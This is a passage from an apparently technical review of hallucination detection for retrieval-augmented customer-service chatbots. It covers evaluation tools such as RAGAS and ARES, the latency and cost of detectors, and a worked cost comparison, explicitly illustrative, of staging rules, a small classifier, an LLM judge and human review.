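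The shares are hard to trust. Guo calls them "production frequencies", but the section presenting them does not identify the systems they came from, how many failures they cover or who classified them. They are also not simple counts of papers, since a search that returns related but inadequate documents appears in 84 of 153 papers but has a 9.4% share of failures.

The 17.1% doesn't follow from the table. Weighting each detection rate by the failure's share gives 19.6%, and a plain average gives 16.7%. Guo also tested RAGAS on 400 answers that experts had confirmed as unfaithful, and it flagged only 36.8%, about half the rate in the table. Using that figure instead lowers the weighted total to 15.8%. All these calculations support the broad conclusion that the tools miss most of the listed failures, but only if the unexplained shares are roughly right.

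Instruction failures were far rarer in another study, *RAGalyst* (2025), in which GPT-5 sorted the causes of faulty answers about military, cybersecurity and engineering documents. It attributed about 0.1% to "instruction inconsistency" and 71.3% to excessive detail. The researchers checked its classifications on only 30 questions. The gap between 0.1% and 5.2% probably depends on how many instructions the prompts contained and how each study defined a failure. In *The Instruction Gap*, whose prompts contained many business rules, even the best model averaged more than one violation per answer.

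Guo's experiment on 500 questions is more directly useful for monitoring. RAGAS's average faithfulness score fell from 0.88 to 0.71 when Guo replaced the top retrieved document, and from 0.88 to 0.74 when a weaker model wrote the answers. An operator who saw only this drop would not know whether to repair the search or the model. ARES's score for the relevance of the retrieved passages fell from 0.92 to 0.59 when the document was replaced, but only to 0.89 with the weaker model, so tracking both scores would help locate the fault.

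### Delay and small talk

Checking an answer before the customer sees it makes the customer wait longer. Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues (2024) raised this problem in *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild*, which used customer-service conversations from four large brands. They argued that existing detectors ignored speed and could not handle sentences that no document can verify, such as small talk and questions.

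For example, the shop's chatbot might write "Thanks for getting in touch! Would you like to start a return?" The returns policy supports neither sentence, so a detector that requires evidence for every sentence would raise two false alarms. A first step can separate factual claims from the rest, but it has to work on parts of sentences, because a sentence like "Happy to help, and return shipping is free!" combines small talk with a hallucinated claim.

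The delay from a single check may now be tolerable. Do Rosario and colleagues found that three commercial RAG products took a median of 7 to 12 seconds to answer. The GPT-4o judge that Yang and Huang timed took about half a second, which would add 4% to 7% to the response time. Methods that generate many new answers, such as SelfCheckGPT, would add much more.

Cost is another reason to use small models where possible. Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2025), who work for the evaluation company Galileo, argued that no existing detector was accurate, fast and cheap at the same time. Their small classifier, Luna, catches most of RAGTruth's hallucinated answers, but almost half its flags are wrong. That is poor for a final verdict but reasonable for a first filter. *RAGulator* (Poey, Liu and Zhong) tested detectors on banks' credit policies and sustainability reports, and also favoured a small trained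 model for its speed and simplicity.

### Running cheap checks before expensive ones

An operator can run fixed rules on every answer, then a small classifier, and send only suspicious answers to an LLM judge. People review whatever the judge flags. A failed rule should trigger action without confirmation from the later stages, because they usually can't detect the faults that rules catch. For instance, code can send an answer that lacks a citation straight back to the model.

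The following example is illustrative, and all its rates and prices are invented. The shop's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day, and 400 of them contain a hallucination. The checks have these properties:

- Fixed rules check citations and format, at a negligible cost.
- The classifier catches 90% of hallucinated answers, wrongly flags 20% of sound ones and costs $0.0002 per answer.
- The judge catches 85% of the hallucinated answers it reads, wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones and costs $0.01 per answer.
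- A person's review costs $1 per answer and is always right.

The classifier flags 360 hallucinated answers and 1,920 sound ones. The judge checks these 2,280 answers and flags 306 hallucinated ones and 192 sound ones, which leaves 498 for people to review. The daily cost is $2 for the classifier, $22.80 for the judge and $498 for the reviewers.

| Checks after the fixed rules | Answers the judge reads | Answers people review | Hallucinated answers found | Daily cost |
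|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, then judge | 2,280 | 498 | 306 | $523 |
| Judge alone | 10,000 | 1,300 | 340 | $1,400 |
| Classifier alone | 0 | 2,280 | 360 | $2,282 |

Running the classifier before the judge saves $75 in net computing costs and $802 in reviews compared with using the judge alone, mostly because reviewers receive fewer false alarms. It also misses 34 more hallucinated answers, because both models must flag an error for it to be caught. Running the judge on every answer therefore costs about $26 for each additional error found, which is worth paying if an error could lead to a claim like Moffatt's, but not if most errors are trivial.

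The calculation assumes that the two models make independent mistakes. If they tend to misjudge the same answers, staging saves less. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 30% of the sound answers that the classifier sends it, instead of 10%. People would then review 882 answers instead of 498, and the daily cost would rise to $907.

Reviewing flagged answers shows the system's precision but not how many errors it misses. In this example, no one reviews the 9,502 unflagged answers, and 94 of them are hallucinated. To estimate that number, the shop would have to review a random sample of the unflagged answers. A sample of 300 would contain about three hallucinated answers, so few that the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 20 to 275 missed errors a day. The shop could narrow the interval by combining samples over several weeks, as long as the model, the prompt and the documents stayed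 the same.
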